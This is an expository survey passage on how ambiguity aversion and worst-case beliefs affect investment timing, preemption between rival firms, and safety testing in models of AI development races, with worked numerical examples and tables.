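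Ambiguity can encourage even a firm without rivals to invest. Coiculescu and colleagues mention a model by Miao and Wang in which it does so because investing resolves the ambiguity. In *Financing Innovation Under Ambiguity*, Cao, Duan and Liu model a single entrepreneur and find that borrowing speeds up investment, more so when ambiguity is greater. In *Uncertainty and innovation*, Dicks and Fulghieri (2024) find that uncertainty aversion can make investors swing between pessimism and optimism about innovative ventures, producing waves of innovation in particular industries.

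In the drug example, a company without rivals loses nothing by not investing. Only investing is ambiguous, so an ambiguity-averse firm avoids it. When a rival's success would take away existing business, as in the two-firm example, doing nothing is ambiguous too. If the firm in that example expects its rival to stay out, it will pay up to 4 for the research if it is maxmin and up to 7 if it is Bayesian. If it expects the rival to invest, it will pay up to 9 if it is maxmin and up to 6 if it is Bayesian.

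An ambiguity-averse firm's decision therefore depends more on what it expects its rival to do. If the research costs 5, a Bayesian firm invests regardless of what it expects from the rival, while a maxmin firm invests only if it expects the rival to invest. Two maxmin firms may therefore both invest or both stay out. This example doesn't establish Beauchêne's finding that investment becomes more likely overall, which comes from a fuller model.

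## The timing of the first move under worst-case beliefs

A firm that has finished its research still has to decide when to enter the market. Entering later is often better, because demand may grow and costs may fall, but if the firm waits, its rival may enter first.

### Why firms move too early

Suppose two identical firms can each launch a product. Launching first is worth 5 in year 1, 20 in year 2, 35 in year 3, 45 in year 4 and 50 in year 5. The firm that launches second earns 20 whatever the date. A firm with no rival would wait until year 5. But if its rival plans to launch in year 5, the firm does better to launch in year 4, and the rival then does better to launch in year 3. Each firm keeps moving its launch ahead of the other's until year 2, when launching first is worth no more than launching second. One firm launches then, and both earn 20.

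Economists call moving early to forestall a rival preemption. When preemption removes the leader's extra gain, they call the result rent equalization. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) describes Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 article as the seminal analysis of preemption games. Fudenberg and Tirole required each firm's plan to be its best choice from every date onwards, which rules out empty threats to launch early.

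In later models, demand fluctuates randomly, and firms decide how high it must be before they enter. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014) works through an example with two firms and a single prior. The preemption region is the set of demand levels at which both firms would rather lead than follow. A firm that hesitates in this region becomes the follower (*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, 2015).

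### One firm and an uncertain market

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) studies a firm without rivals that must build a factory to use its patent. It starts with two periods. Suppose the factory costs 100, the interest rate is zero, this year's profit would be 40, and next year's would be 160 in a boom or 40 in a slump. If the firm waits a year, it builds only in a boom.

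| Firm's situation | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Boom has an even chance | 40 | 30 |
| Same chance, but profits of 200 or 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Chance of a boom between 1/4 and 3/4, maxmin | 10 | 15 |

More risk and more ambiguity both make the firm wait. As in the earlier drug example, risk raises the patent's value (here from 40 to 50) and ambiguity lowers it (to 15). Ambiguity lowers the factory's value more than the unused patent's, since a firm that hasn't built loses nothing in a slump.

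Nishimura and Ozaki then let profit change continuously, with random shocks around a growth rate μ. The same events are possible under all of their priors, and in this kind of model that means the size of the shocks, σ, must also be the same. The firm can therefore be unsure only of the growth rate, which lies between μ − κσ and μ + κσ, where κ measures the ambiguity. The worst case is always the lowest rate, μ − κσ.

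Suppose the factory costs 100, future profits are discounted at 10% a year, and profit has an expected growth rate μ of 4% a year and volatility σ of 10%. A firm that is sure of the growth rate builds once profit reaches 11.1 a year. If growth may be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.5%, the firm waits until profit reaches 11.8, and if it may be anywhere from −1% to 9%, the firm waits until profit reaches 13.1.

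Ambiguity can shorten waiting as well as lengthen it. Nishimura and Ozaki found that it makes a job seeker accept an offer sooner. Taking a job ends the uncertainty, whereas building a factory exposes the firm to it.

### Fear of the market and fear of the competitor

Hellmann and Thijssen (2018), in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?*, add a rival to this model. In their main example, a firm alone in the market earns 1.8X a year, where X is the level of demand. Once both firms are in, each earns X, and a firm that hasn't entered earns nothing. Entry costs 100 for firm 1 and 120 for firm 2. The discount rate, μ and σ are the same as above, and both firms use the maxmin rule with the same range of growth rates.

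A follower has no further moves by its rival to worry about, so it fears low growth, like Nishimura and Ozaki's single firm. If growth may be between 1.5% and 6.5%, firm 1 would follow when X reaches 11.79 and firm 2 when X reaches 14.15.

Low growth lowers the leader's profits, but high growth brings X to the rival's entry point sooner and ends the leader's monopoly. Hellmann and Thijssen call these two worries "fear of the market" and "fear of the competitor".

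Suppose for a moment that the leader plans for the lowest growth rate throughout. Its value is then

1.8X/(r − μ) − (X/x_F)^β · 0.8x_F/(r − μ) − I

where r is the discount rate, μ is the lowest growth rate, x_F is the rival's entry point and I is the entry cost. The first term is what a permanent monopoly would be worth. The second is the profit lost when the rival enters, discounted by (X/x_F)^β because that may be a long way off. The exponent β is the positive solution of ½σ²β(β−1) + μβ − r = 0, and it is higher when growth is lower.

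When X is just below x_F, a 1% rise in demand raises the first term by 1% and the second by β%. The leader's value therefore falls as demand rises if 0.8β > 1.8, or equivalently if the share of profit it loses to entry (0.8/1.8, or 44%) is greater than 1/β. In that case, the leader's worst-case belief is that demand will grow quickly.

For the range of 1.5% to 6.5%, 1/β is 28%, so the condition holds. In this example, it holds even if growth may differ from 4% by only 0.2 percentage points. Hellmann and Thijssen find that a leader is most likely to fear high growth when shocks are small, ambiguity is high and being alone in the market is much more profitable than sharing it.

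In the full solution, the growth rate firm 1 plans for switches at a level of X below firm 2's entry point. If firm 1 leads, its future revenue is worth most, about 177, when X is 11.59. That value falls to 166 when X reaches 14.15 and firm 2 enters, even though demand is higher. Firm 1 therefore plans for growth of 1.5% while X is below 11.59 and 6.5% once X is above it.

If firm 2 leads instead, it switches growth rates at a demand of 9.66, because firm 1 would follow sooner. At a demand of 10.5, the two firms would use different growth rates to value leadership, although both consider the same rates possible.

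### A smaller preemption region

Hellmann and Thijssen prove that the preemption region for two maxmin firms is never larger than for two Bayesian firms certain of the lowest growth rate, and it can be smaller. A follower's value is the same in both cases. A leader's value under its worst-case prior can't be higher than under the lowest growth rate, because that is one of the rates the firm considers possible. Leading is therefore never more attractive, relative to following, for the maxmin firms than for the Bayesian ones.

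The table applies their formulas to the example. The preemption region depends on firm 2, because firm 1 has lower costs and wants to lead wherever firm 2 does.

| Possible growth rates | Where firm 1 would like to enter | Preemption region | Region if both were certain of the lowest rate | Where firm 1 enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% only | 6.16 | 5.67 to 10.79 | 5.67 to 10.79 | 5.67 |
| 1.5% to 6.5% | 6.55 | 6.42 to 11.40 | 6.37 to 11.50 | 6.42 |
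| −1% to 9% | 7.28 | 7.66 to 12.38 | 7.53 to 12.83 | 7.28 |

In the first two rows, firm 1 has to enter earlier than it would like, because firm 2 would otherwise move first. In the last row, firm 2 doesn't want to lead until X reaches 7.66, so firm 1 enters when it wants to. Hellmann and Thijssen call this outcome a sequential equilibrium.

Most of this delay comes from fear of the market. Firm 1 would also enter at 7.28 if both firms were Bayesians who were certain that growth is −1%. With the middle range, fear of the competitor moves firm 1's entry only from 6.37 to 6.42. This fear has a larger effect at the upper end of the region, where the rival's entry is close.

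### Who gains from ambiguity

Greater ambiguity can raise a firm's value, even when the firm values itself pessimistically. If demand starts at 7.28, firm 1's value is 6.9 when growth may be between 1.5% and 6.5%, and 17.7 when it may be between −1% and 9%. With the narrower range, both firms want to lead and may enter at once, in which case firm 1 would lose 14.3. This risk cancels the whole advantage of leading over following. With the wider range, firm 2 holds back.

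This gain depends partly on which equilibrium one picks. With the narrower range, a demand of 7.28 is already past the level at which firm 1 would like to enter. There is then another equilibrium in which firm 1 enters for certain and firm 2 stays out, and firm 1's value would be about 41. Hellmann and Thijssen assume that the firms fight for the lead in this case, but let firm 1 lead in the sequential equilibrium even at levels where both firms want to lead.

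A Bayesian firm can gain from its rival's ambiguity aversion because the rival waits longer before it is willing to lead, which lets the Bayesian firm wait too. Suppose entry costs each firm 100, firm 1 is certain that growth is 4%, and demand starts at 4. If firm 2 is just as certain, the race to lead brings the first entry forward to a demand of 4.34, and firm 1's value is 9.2. If firm 2 is instead a maxmin player who thinks growth may be between 1% and 7%, it doesn't want to lead until demand reaches 5.36. Firm 1 can wait until then, and its value rises to 17.5.

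Firm 1 gains most when firm 2 is so cautious that firm 1 can enter at 6.16, the level it would choose if it faced no threat. Its value is then 19.7. Hellmann and Thijssen report that a range of 1% to 7% is wide enough for this. But with the equal costs they state, their formulas require a range of roughly −0.6% to 8.6%.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Hellmann and Thijssen (2016) consider a maxmin firm with lower costs than its Bayesian rival. Without ambiguity, the firm with lower costs always leads. In their calculations, the maxmin firm's entry points rise with ambiguity, and the firm loses the lead if ambiguity is high enough.

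These results are all theoretical. Hellmann and Thijssen know of no empirical study of how ambiguity affects the timing of corporate investment. The introduction to the accepted manuscript of their 2018 article promises a historical case, but the manuscript doesn't contain one.

### Consistent plans and the absence of learning

A player with several priors may make a plan and later want to abandon it, as in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, where a sunk fee changed a bet. Nishimura and Ozaki, and later Hellmann and Thijssen, avoid this problem by assuming that the set of priors is strongly rectangular.

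Suppose growth can be low or high in each of the next two years. A set that contains only "low in both years" and "high in both years" isn't rectangular, because it leaves out "low then high" and "high then low". In general, the player has a range of growth rates for each moment, fixed in advance, and a rectangular set contains every way of picking one rate from each range.

Nishimura and Ozaki show why a rectangular set of priors keeps a player's plans consistent. They join the worst prior for the period up to some date to the worst prior for the period after it, and the joined prior is also in the set. The worst case the player sees today therefore includes what it will later regard as the worst case, so it has no reason to change its plan when that date arrives.

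Rectangularity also allows the leader's worst-case growth rate to change. In the worst case, the market grows slowly while the rival is far from entering and faster as the rival's entry approaches. If the leader believed that growth was constant but unknown, no prior in its set would allow for this change.

Under this assumption, the player never learns if the range is the same at every moment. After ten years of steady 4% growth, it still thinks growth may be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.5%. Hellmann and Thijssen compare this to drawing each ball from a new Ellsberg urn instead of drawing repeatedly from the same one. They think the assumption suits a market in which tastes keep changing, but that a model with learning would be better if growth is constant and the player can gradually infer it from sales figures.

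Hellmann and Thijssen expect the effect of learning to depend on the true growth rate. If the true rate is the lowest in the range, the firms gradually rule out the high rates. This doesn't affect a follower, but it makes leading more attractive to a firm that feared high growth, so the preemption region should widen and investment should come earlier. If the true rate is in the middle, leading and following both become more valuable, and Hellmann and Thijssen leave the effect on preemption open. Ambiguity could therefore discourage preemption less as firms gain experience.

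### Rivals who move in secret

In the models above, each firm sees its rival enter. A firm that can't see this may already have lost the lead without knowing it.

Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, studies two Bayesian firms that can pay to find out whether a technology works before they start production. A breakthrough proves that it works, and a breakdown proves that it doesn't. Breakdowns arrive at rate b and breakthroughs at a lower rate a, so while a firm sees neither, its belief p that the technology works rises at rate (b − a)p(1 − p). The first firm to start production earns more, and neither firm sees the other's results or decisions.

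Early on, a firm wants to learn, since it is still unsure and its rival probably hasn't started production. As time passes without bad news, the firm becomes more confident, but it also thinks the rival is more likely to have started. In equilibrium, the firms research for a while and then start production at a random time. If they are fairly optimistic at the start, there is an equilibrium in which each immediately chooses at random whether to produce or give up, without doing any research. This is true even if research is free, because a firm could still lose the lead while it researches.

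Bai concludes that hiding the decision to produce strengthens the motive to preempt, so firms gather less information than in a model by Bobtcheff and co-authors in which investment is visible. The two models also differ in that only Bai's includes breakthroughs.

Other kinds of secrecy can slow a race down. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) let each firm's private information change over time, as when a research team improves its invention. In the equilibria they calculate, firms take longer on average to move than when everyone's information is public, so secrecy delays the disclosure of innovations. Sometimes firms still move sooner than they would if they colluded.

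In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, two players each become able to compete at a random, secret time. A player learns that it has a rival only when the rival moves and ends the game. Competitive pressure doesn't rise or fall steadily over time, and the secrecy tends to preserve some of the gain from moving first.

*Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game* (2019) models players who aren't sure that a rival exists. Each starts with an estimate of the probability that one does and revises it as the game goes on, and players may hide their presence to mislead each other. A player can therefore fear a rival without seeing one, but a Bayesian player can grow less afraid when nothing happens.

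### Worst-case beliefs about a hidden rival

The players in these four models are Bayesian, and Hellmann and Thijssen's firms are unsure about the market, not about when a hidden rival will move. The calculations below are therefore inferences from simple examples, not published results.

Suppose the first firm to launch earns 10 for each year it has prepared, and a firm that launches second earns nothing. The rival's hazard rate for launching may be 0.5 or 2 a year. A firm that prepares for t years expects to earn 10t·e^(−ht) against a rival with a hazard rate of h. It therefore does best to launch after 1/h years, which is two years against the slow rival and six months against the fast one. A Bayesian who thinks the two equally likely launches after about 1.6 years. A maxmin firm launches after six months, because the fast rival is the worst case at every launch date.

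Worst-case beliefs speed up the launch here because waiting exposes the firm to the ambiguity, as it did for the two firms that could take each other's business. In Hellmann and Thijssen's example, worst-case beliefs delayed entry.

The effect can reverse if launching second still pays. Suppose the first firm to launch earns a fixed bonus and the two firms otherwise earn the same. A month's delay then costs a firm the bonus multiplied by the chance that the rival launches in that month. In the first month this chance is 15% for the fast rival and 4% for the slow one. In the thirteenth month it is 2.1% for the fast rival and 2.5% for the slow one, because the fast rival has probably launched already. Worst-case beliefs therefore increase the pressure on a firm that expects to be ready within about eleven months and reduce it for a firm that needs longer.

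If a maxmin firm can't rule out that its rival has already launched, the worst case at every launch date is that the bonus for launching first is gone. The firm therefore prepares for as long as it would without a rival.

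## Safety testing against a rival of unknown strength

In the previous examples, a firm prepared for longer because a later launch earned more. Developers also delay a launch to test whether the product is safe, and a developer that skips the tests to beat a rival may harm others as well as itself. Models of AI races focus on the choice between testing and launching sooner. The players in these models are Bayesian or know each other's strength exactly, so the models serve as benchmarks for a player with worst-case beliefs.

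### Giving up safety to win

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise, there is a disaster that harms everyone.

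A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. With full enmity (e = 1), a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), μ represents how hard the technology is to build relative to how hard it is to make fully safe.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases that differ in what the teams know about capability. The table shows their model for two teams with full enmity and a μ of 2.

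| What each team knows | Safety level it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability x | x/2 | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The leader chooses the gap between them, up to 1; the laggard chooses 0 | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of being ahead, so it has little reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. When both capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all precautions and the leader takes only as many as its lead allows. Two evenly matched teams therefore take no precautions.

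The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* reports that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger and that, surprisingly, information also increases it. But information about rivals can also reduce the danger. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 65% when capabilities are private and 63% when they are public.

### Races that depend partly on luck

In this model, the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, and a state with a score of k beats a rival with a score of k′ with probability

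e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, each state wins half the time whatever it does. As m grows, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, because even a tiny lead becomes almost certain to win.

When states know nothing about capability or know only their own, a more decisive race is always more dangerous, unless there was no risk to begin with. Cutting corners brings little benefit if luck mostly decides the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues also show that private knowledge of one's own capability is never safer than no knowledge. When both capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut more corners. With a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above 6 and less dangerous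 when it is below.

These results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests can also go wrong, each state gains less from its own precautions, because they only partly protect it. With full enmity, a μ of 2 and a highly decisive race, states that know nothing about capability choose a safety level of 1 when only the winner creates risk, but 0.5 when winner and loser contribute equally.

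Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of private capabilities. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the rush to America's belief that it was weak.

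The model assumes that states know the true distribution of capabilities, however, so it doesn't explain why the Air Force overestimated its rival. A maxmin state that couldn't rule out a strong rival would act as if it had overestimated its rival, even with sound intelligence.

### Safety as the profit in an auction

With full enmity, a team that knows only its own capability is like a bidder in a first-price auction. The team gets nothing if it loses. If it wins, its expected payoff is its safety level, which is its capability minus its score. Capability corresponds to the bidder's value, the score to the bid, and safety to the profit. Maxmin bidders bid more than Bayesians in such auctions, so maxmin teams should choose higher scores and less safety. This is an inference from the auction results, not a published finding about AI races.

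When μ is 2, the true chance that a rival's capability is below t is t/2. Suppose maxmin teams can't rule out stronger rivals, and the lowest value they consider possible for this chance is (t/2)². A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/3 instead of x/2, and the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 56%.

With less enmity, a weak team can have more to fear from a rival slightly ahead of it than from one far ahead. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a team with a capability of 0.6 faces a Bayesian rival. The team's own safety level would be 0.4, so winning is worth 0.4 to it. A rival with a capability of 2 would win with full safety, which is worth 0.5 to the team. A rival with a capability of 0.7 would also win, but with a safety level of only 0.47, which is worth 0.23 to the team.

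### Laggards who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an early draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over time. Each state has a level of technical knowledge, which may rise by one step each period. A state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. More advanced versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, which is always worse for a state than losing.

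When enmity is moderate, or the lagging state has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, it waits, and the risk is lower than in a close race. When enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it deploys a version it barely understands. The shared risk then falls if the lagging state catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how players behave when they fall behind.

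Better safety research can raise the chance that this race ends in disaster, even though it makes the technology safer, because states become more willing to deploy it. In one example, the enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version available to a state has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys it while the gap lasts. If research brings that chance below about 17%, both deploy it immediately.

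In Stafford and colleagues' model, each state can see the other's knowledge, so neither has to guess whether it is behind. A state that couldn't see its rival's knowledge and planned for a more advanced rival would presumably act like the laggard, waiting if enmity was moderate and gambling if it was high.

### When everyone bears the catastrophe

It might seem that a large enough catastrophe would stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't if both sides suffer equally. Two states can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. Success is worth V to the state that deploys first, and a failure costs each state D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

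Deploying first: πV − (1−π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy first: −(1−π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1−π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If I is 10, π is one half and D is 100, the range runs from 20 to 120. Doubling D raises the upper end to 220.

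The result assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys at the same moment with the same chance of failure. If the rival would keep testing, holding back would make a catastrophe less likely and D would no longer cancel.

Tan relaxes the assumption of equal safety but keeps the one about timing. A state that thinks its own deployment would be safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D times the difference between the two probabilities of success. In the example, if the state puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, the premium is 10. This cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the state will deploy for any positive V.

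Worst-case beliefs can create such a premium even when neither state is safer. Suppose a state's best guess is that both would succeed half the time. It has inspected its own system and is sure that its chance is between 0.45 and 0.55. It has no doubt about the rival's speed but knows less about the rival's care, so it thinks the rival's chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A Bayesian state that averages each range sees no difference and deploys only if V is above 20. A maxmin state compares the worst cases, 0.45 and 0.3, sees a premium of 15, and deploys whatever V is.

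Tan mentions Knightian uncertainty only when discussing how bad a failure would be. He argues that a penalty for deploying without a safety certificate would deter states because they can't dismiss the possibility of extinction. Without such a penalty, fear of a larger catastrophe changes nothing in his formulas, because the size of the catastrophe, D, cancels out. Tan also says that uncertainty about how close a rival is to deployment makes states hurry, but he doesn't include this in any equation.

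Firms in another model also keep racing even when they expect a bad result. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that safety falls as the number of firms grows, because each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed. A firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too.

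### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Other models are used to find when two rivals could both hold back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

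Accelerating against a country that develops normally brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is less than c, there are two equilibria, one in which both develop normally and one in which both accelerate.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is one quarter and c is 30. The gain from accelerating is 20, less than the cost of 30, so two countries that trust each other develop normally.

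| | Rival develops normally | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Develop normally | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

A country does better to accelerate if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is above one third. Whichever choice it makes, its worst case is that the rival accelerates. A maxmin country therefore accelerates if it can't rule out a chance above one third, even if its best guess is much lower. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same complete information, and list incomplete information as an extension. They recommend verification, which would help by lowering the highest chance of an accelerating rival that a country has to consider.

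*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) considers whether states would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%, while pausing carries no risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. The state that is ahead is more likely to win. The parameter σ measures how unsure the states are that the technology can be built.

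Their formulas give the lowest C at which a state pauses. The figures below are for two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race.

| Uncertainty about the technology (σ) | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing attractive at a lower C, because a sprint is less likely to decide the race. Between the two thresholds in each row, a state wants to pause only if it trusts its rival to pause. At a σ of 0.1, a state that plans for its rival to race would pause only if it thought a catastrophe was about nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

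Roussel and colleagues assume that the states know which of them is ahead and by how much, but conjecture that uncertainty about this gap would make a pause easier to sustain. Their formulas support this for a Bayesian state in at least one case. Suppose σ is 0.1, the rival is pausing, and a state thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind by 0.1. It pauses if C is above 1.4, compared with 1.6 if it knew the two were level.

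Uncertainty about the gap makes a Bayesian state more willing to pause but a maxmin state less willing. The maxmin state acts on its worst case, which is that it is behind, and a state that is behind gains more from a sprint. It therefore pauses only if C is above 2.8.

### How long to test

No published AI race model appears to give its players maxmin beliefs about a rival's capability. Nehama's players hold worst-case beliefs about a rival's type, but in general games, not AI races. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal capabilities become visible to others only after a lag. It also describes a race model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which focuses on how quickly firms can monitor each other and on their beliefs about the opponent's rationality. The rest of this section therefore uses a simple example, with results that are calculations rather than published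 findings.

Suppose that testing for τ years makes a launch safe with probability 1 − e^(−λτ). Tan uses the same function. The rate λ measures how quickly tests find and fix problems, and each further month of testing helps less than the one before. The rival launches at a constant hazard rate of h, which doesn't depend on what the player does. A safe launch is worth 1 to the player, an unsafe one is worth 0, and so is losing. The expected payoff is the chance that the rival hasn't launched by τ, multiplied by the chance that the player's launch is safe:

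e^(−hτ) · (1 − e^(−λτ))

Another day of testing makes the launch a little safer but carries the risk that the rival launches that day. The two effects balance at

τ = ln(1 + λ/h) / λ

and the launch is then safe with probability λ/(λ+h). For example, with a λ of 1 a year, a player who knows that h is 0.25 tests for 1.61 years, which makes the launch 80% safe. If h is 1, the player tests for 0.69 years and the launch is 50% safe.

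Now suppose the player doesn't know which of these two rivals it faces. A faster rival lowers the payoff for any testing time, so a maxmin player plans for the fast rival (h = 1) and tests for 0.69 years. A Bayesian who thinks the two equally likely tests for about 1.13 years, and its launch has a 68% chance of being safe. Against the slow rival, the maxmin player's expected payoff is 0.42 and the Bayesian's is 0.51. Against the fast rival, the maxmin player gets 0.25 and the Bayesian gets 0.22.

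### When losing is better or worse than a failed launch

Losing may be better than causing a disaster, or the player may think it worse. If losing is worth L, the payoff from testing for τ years is

L + e^(−hτ) · (1 − e^(−λτ) − L)

The bracket compares the value of launching at τ with the value of losing. If launching is worth more, the worst case is a fast rival, which stops the player from launching, and if losing is worth more, it is a slow rival, which lets the player go ahead with a bad launch. For example, if L is 0.5 and the player plans to launch after 0.3 years, its launch would be only 26% safe, and it would be better off if the rival launched first.

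This doesn't make the maxmin player plan for the slow rival, however. A player can always go on testing until its launch is worth more than losing, and it does better to do so. At any testing time it would actually choose, the fast rival is the worst case. The best time against a rival with a known hazard rate is

τ = [ln(1 + λ/h) − ln(1 − L)] / λ

The worse losing is, the sooner the player launches. If L is −1, meaning that losing is as far below a disaster as a safe launch is above it, the maxmin player doesn't test at all, while the Bayesian still tests for 0.31 years. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Stafford and colleagues, a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster, so L can't be negative. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster has much less reason to test.

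Tan's shared catastrophe also fits this formula. Suppose a safe launch is worth V, a disaster costs D whoever causes it, and the rival's launch would be safe with probability q. On a scale where a disaster is 0 and a safe win is 1, the value of losing, L, is qD/(V+D). If D is ten times V and q is one half, L is 0.45, and a player facing a rival with an h of 1 tests for 1.30 years instead of 0.69. The size of the catastrophe matters because the rival doesn't launch as soon as the player decides to keep testing. But if the player fears that the rival's launch is certain to cause a disaster, q is zero, and the player goes back to testing for 0.69 years however large D is.

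### Fear of the technology

The player may also be unsure how well its tests work. A lower λ makes a launch less safe after any amount of testing, so the worst case is the lowest λ the player considers possible. Suppose losing is worth 0 and the rival's hazard rate is 1. A player who fears that λ could be as low as 0.5 will test for 0.81 years, while one who is sure that λ is 1 will test for 0.69. If λ is really 1, the longer testing makes the launch 56% safe instead of 50%.

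Fear of the rival shortens testing. Fear of the technology lengthens it, but only up to a limit when losing is worth 0. However slow the tests are, the player never tests for longer than 1/h years, the rival's average time to launch. With an h of 1, the limit is one year, so a maxmin player who fears both always tests for less time than the Bayesian, who tests for 1.13 years.

The balance changes with the value of losing. The table gives testing times in years. The Bayesian is sure that λ is 1 and thinks h is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.

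| Value of losing | Bayesian | Maxmin, fears a fast rival | Maxmin, fears a fast rival and slow tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

When losing is worth 0.5, a rival's victory is tolerable, so the maxmin player fears the technology more than the rival and tests for longer than the Bayesian. When losing is worth −0.5, both fears are reasons to launch early. A player who thinks its tests work slowly expects little benefit from each extra month of testing, and each month risks a loss it badly wants to avoid, so it launches at once.

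In the table, the player considers every combination of rival and technology possible. A developer may instead think that the two are correlated, because a technology that is easy for one team is easy for the other. Suppose losing is worth 0 and the developer has two theories. In the first, the technology is easy, and λ and h are both 1. In the second, it is hard, λ is 0.2 and h is 0.1. A Bayesian sure of the first theory would test for 0.69 years, and one sure of the second would test for 5.5 years.

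The maxmin developer tests for 1.29 years. If it launched sooner, its worst case would be that the technology is hard and the launch is unsafe. If it launched later, its worst case would be that the technology is easy and the rival launches first. A maxmin developer that treated the speed of its tests and the speed of its rival as unrelated would plan for slow tests and a fast rival at once, and would launch after 0.91 years.

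## Hiding or revealing strength from a player who assumes the worst

The maxmin player in the testing example cuts its tests short because it can't rule out a fast rival. If the rival is slow and can prove it, the player tests for more than twice as long, which makes its launch safer. The rival benefits too, because its chance of launching first rises from 16% to 33%. In a lottery contest, the rival often does better by not revealing its strength.

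### When disclosure calms a contest

In a lottery contest for a prize V = 100, a maxmin player assumes that its rival will exert the highest effort y it can't rule out, and makes its best reply, √(Vy) − y. If the rival's effort may be anywhere from 4 to 81, the player assumes 81 and spends 9. It would spend 25 if it learned that the rival will spend 25, and 16 if it learned that the rival will spend 4. A rival who spends 25 wins 74% of the time if the player doesn't know the rival's effort and 50% if it does.

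Now suppose the range is 4 to 25. The player spends 25 if it learns nothing more, but only 16 if it learns that the rival will spend 4. A rival this weak gains from proving it, because its chance of winning rises from 14% to 20%.

Disclosure therefore calms the contest when the feared rival is about equal to the player, and it can provoke the player when the feared rival looked unbeatable. If the highest feared effort is H, news that the rival will spend y lowers the player's effort only when √y + √H is below √V. For a prize of 100:

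| Highest effort the player fears | Effort without disclosure | Disclosure lowers effort if the rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | less than 25 |
| 36 | 24 | less than 16 |
| 49 | 21 | less than 9 |
| 64 | 16 | less than 4 |
| 81 | 9 | less than 1 |
| 100 | 0 | no amount |

These figures hold the rival's effort fixed, but the pattern also holds when the rival adjusts its effort. Suppose the player values the prize at 100 and the rival values it at either 100 or 900. In equilibrium the player spends 9, and the rival spends 21 if its value is 100 and 81 if its value is 900. The rival with a value of 100 earns 49. If it proved its value, both would spend 25 and earn 25, so secrecy is worth 24 to it. Secrecy is worth less than 8 against a Bayesian who thinks the two values equally likely, because the Bayesian spends 18.4. A Bayesian firm also profited from its rival's ambiguity aversion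 in the market-entry models.

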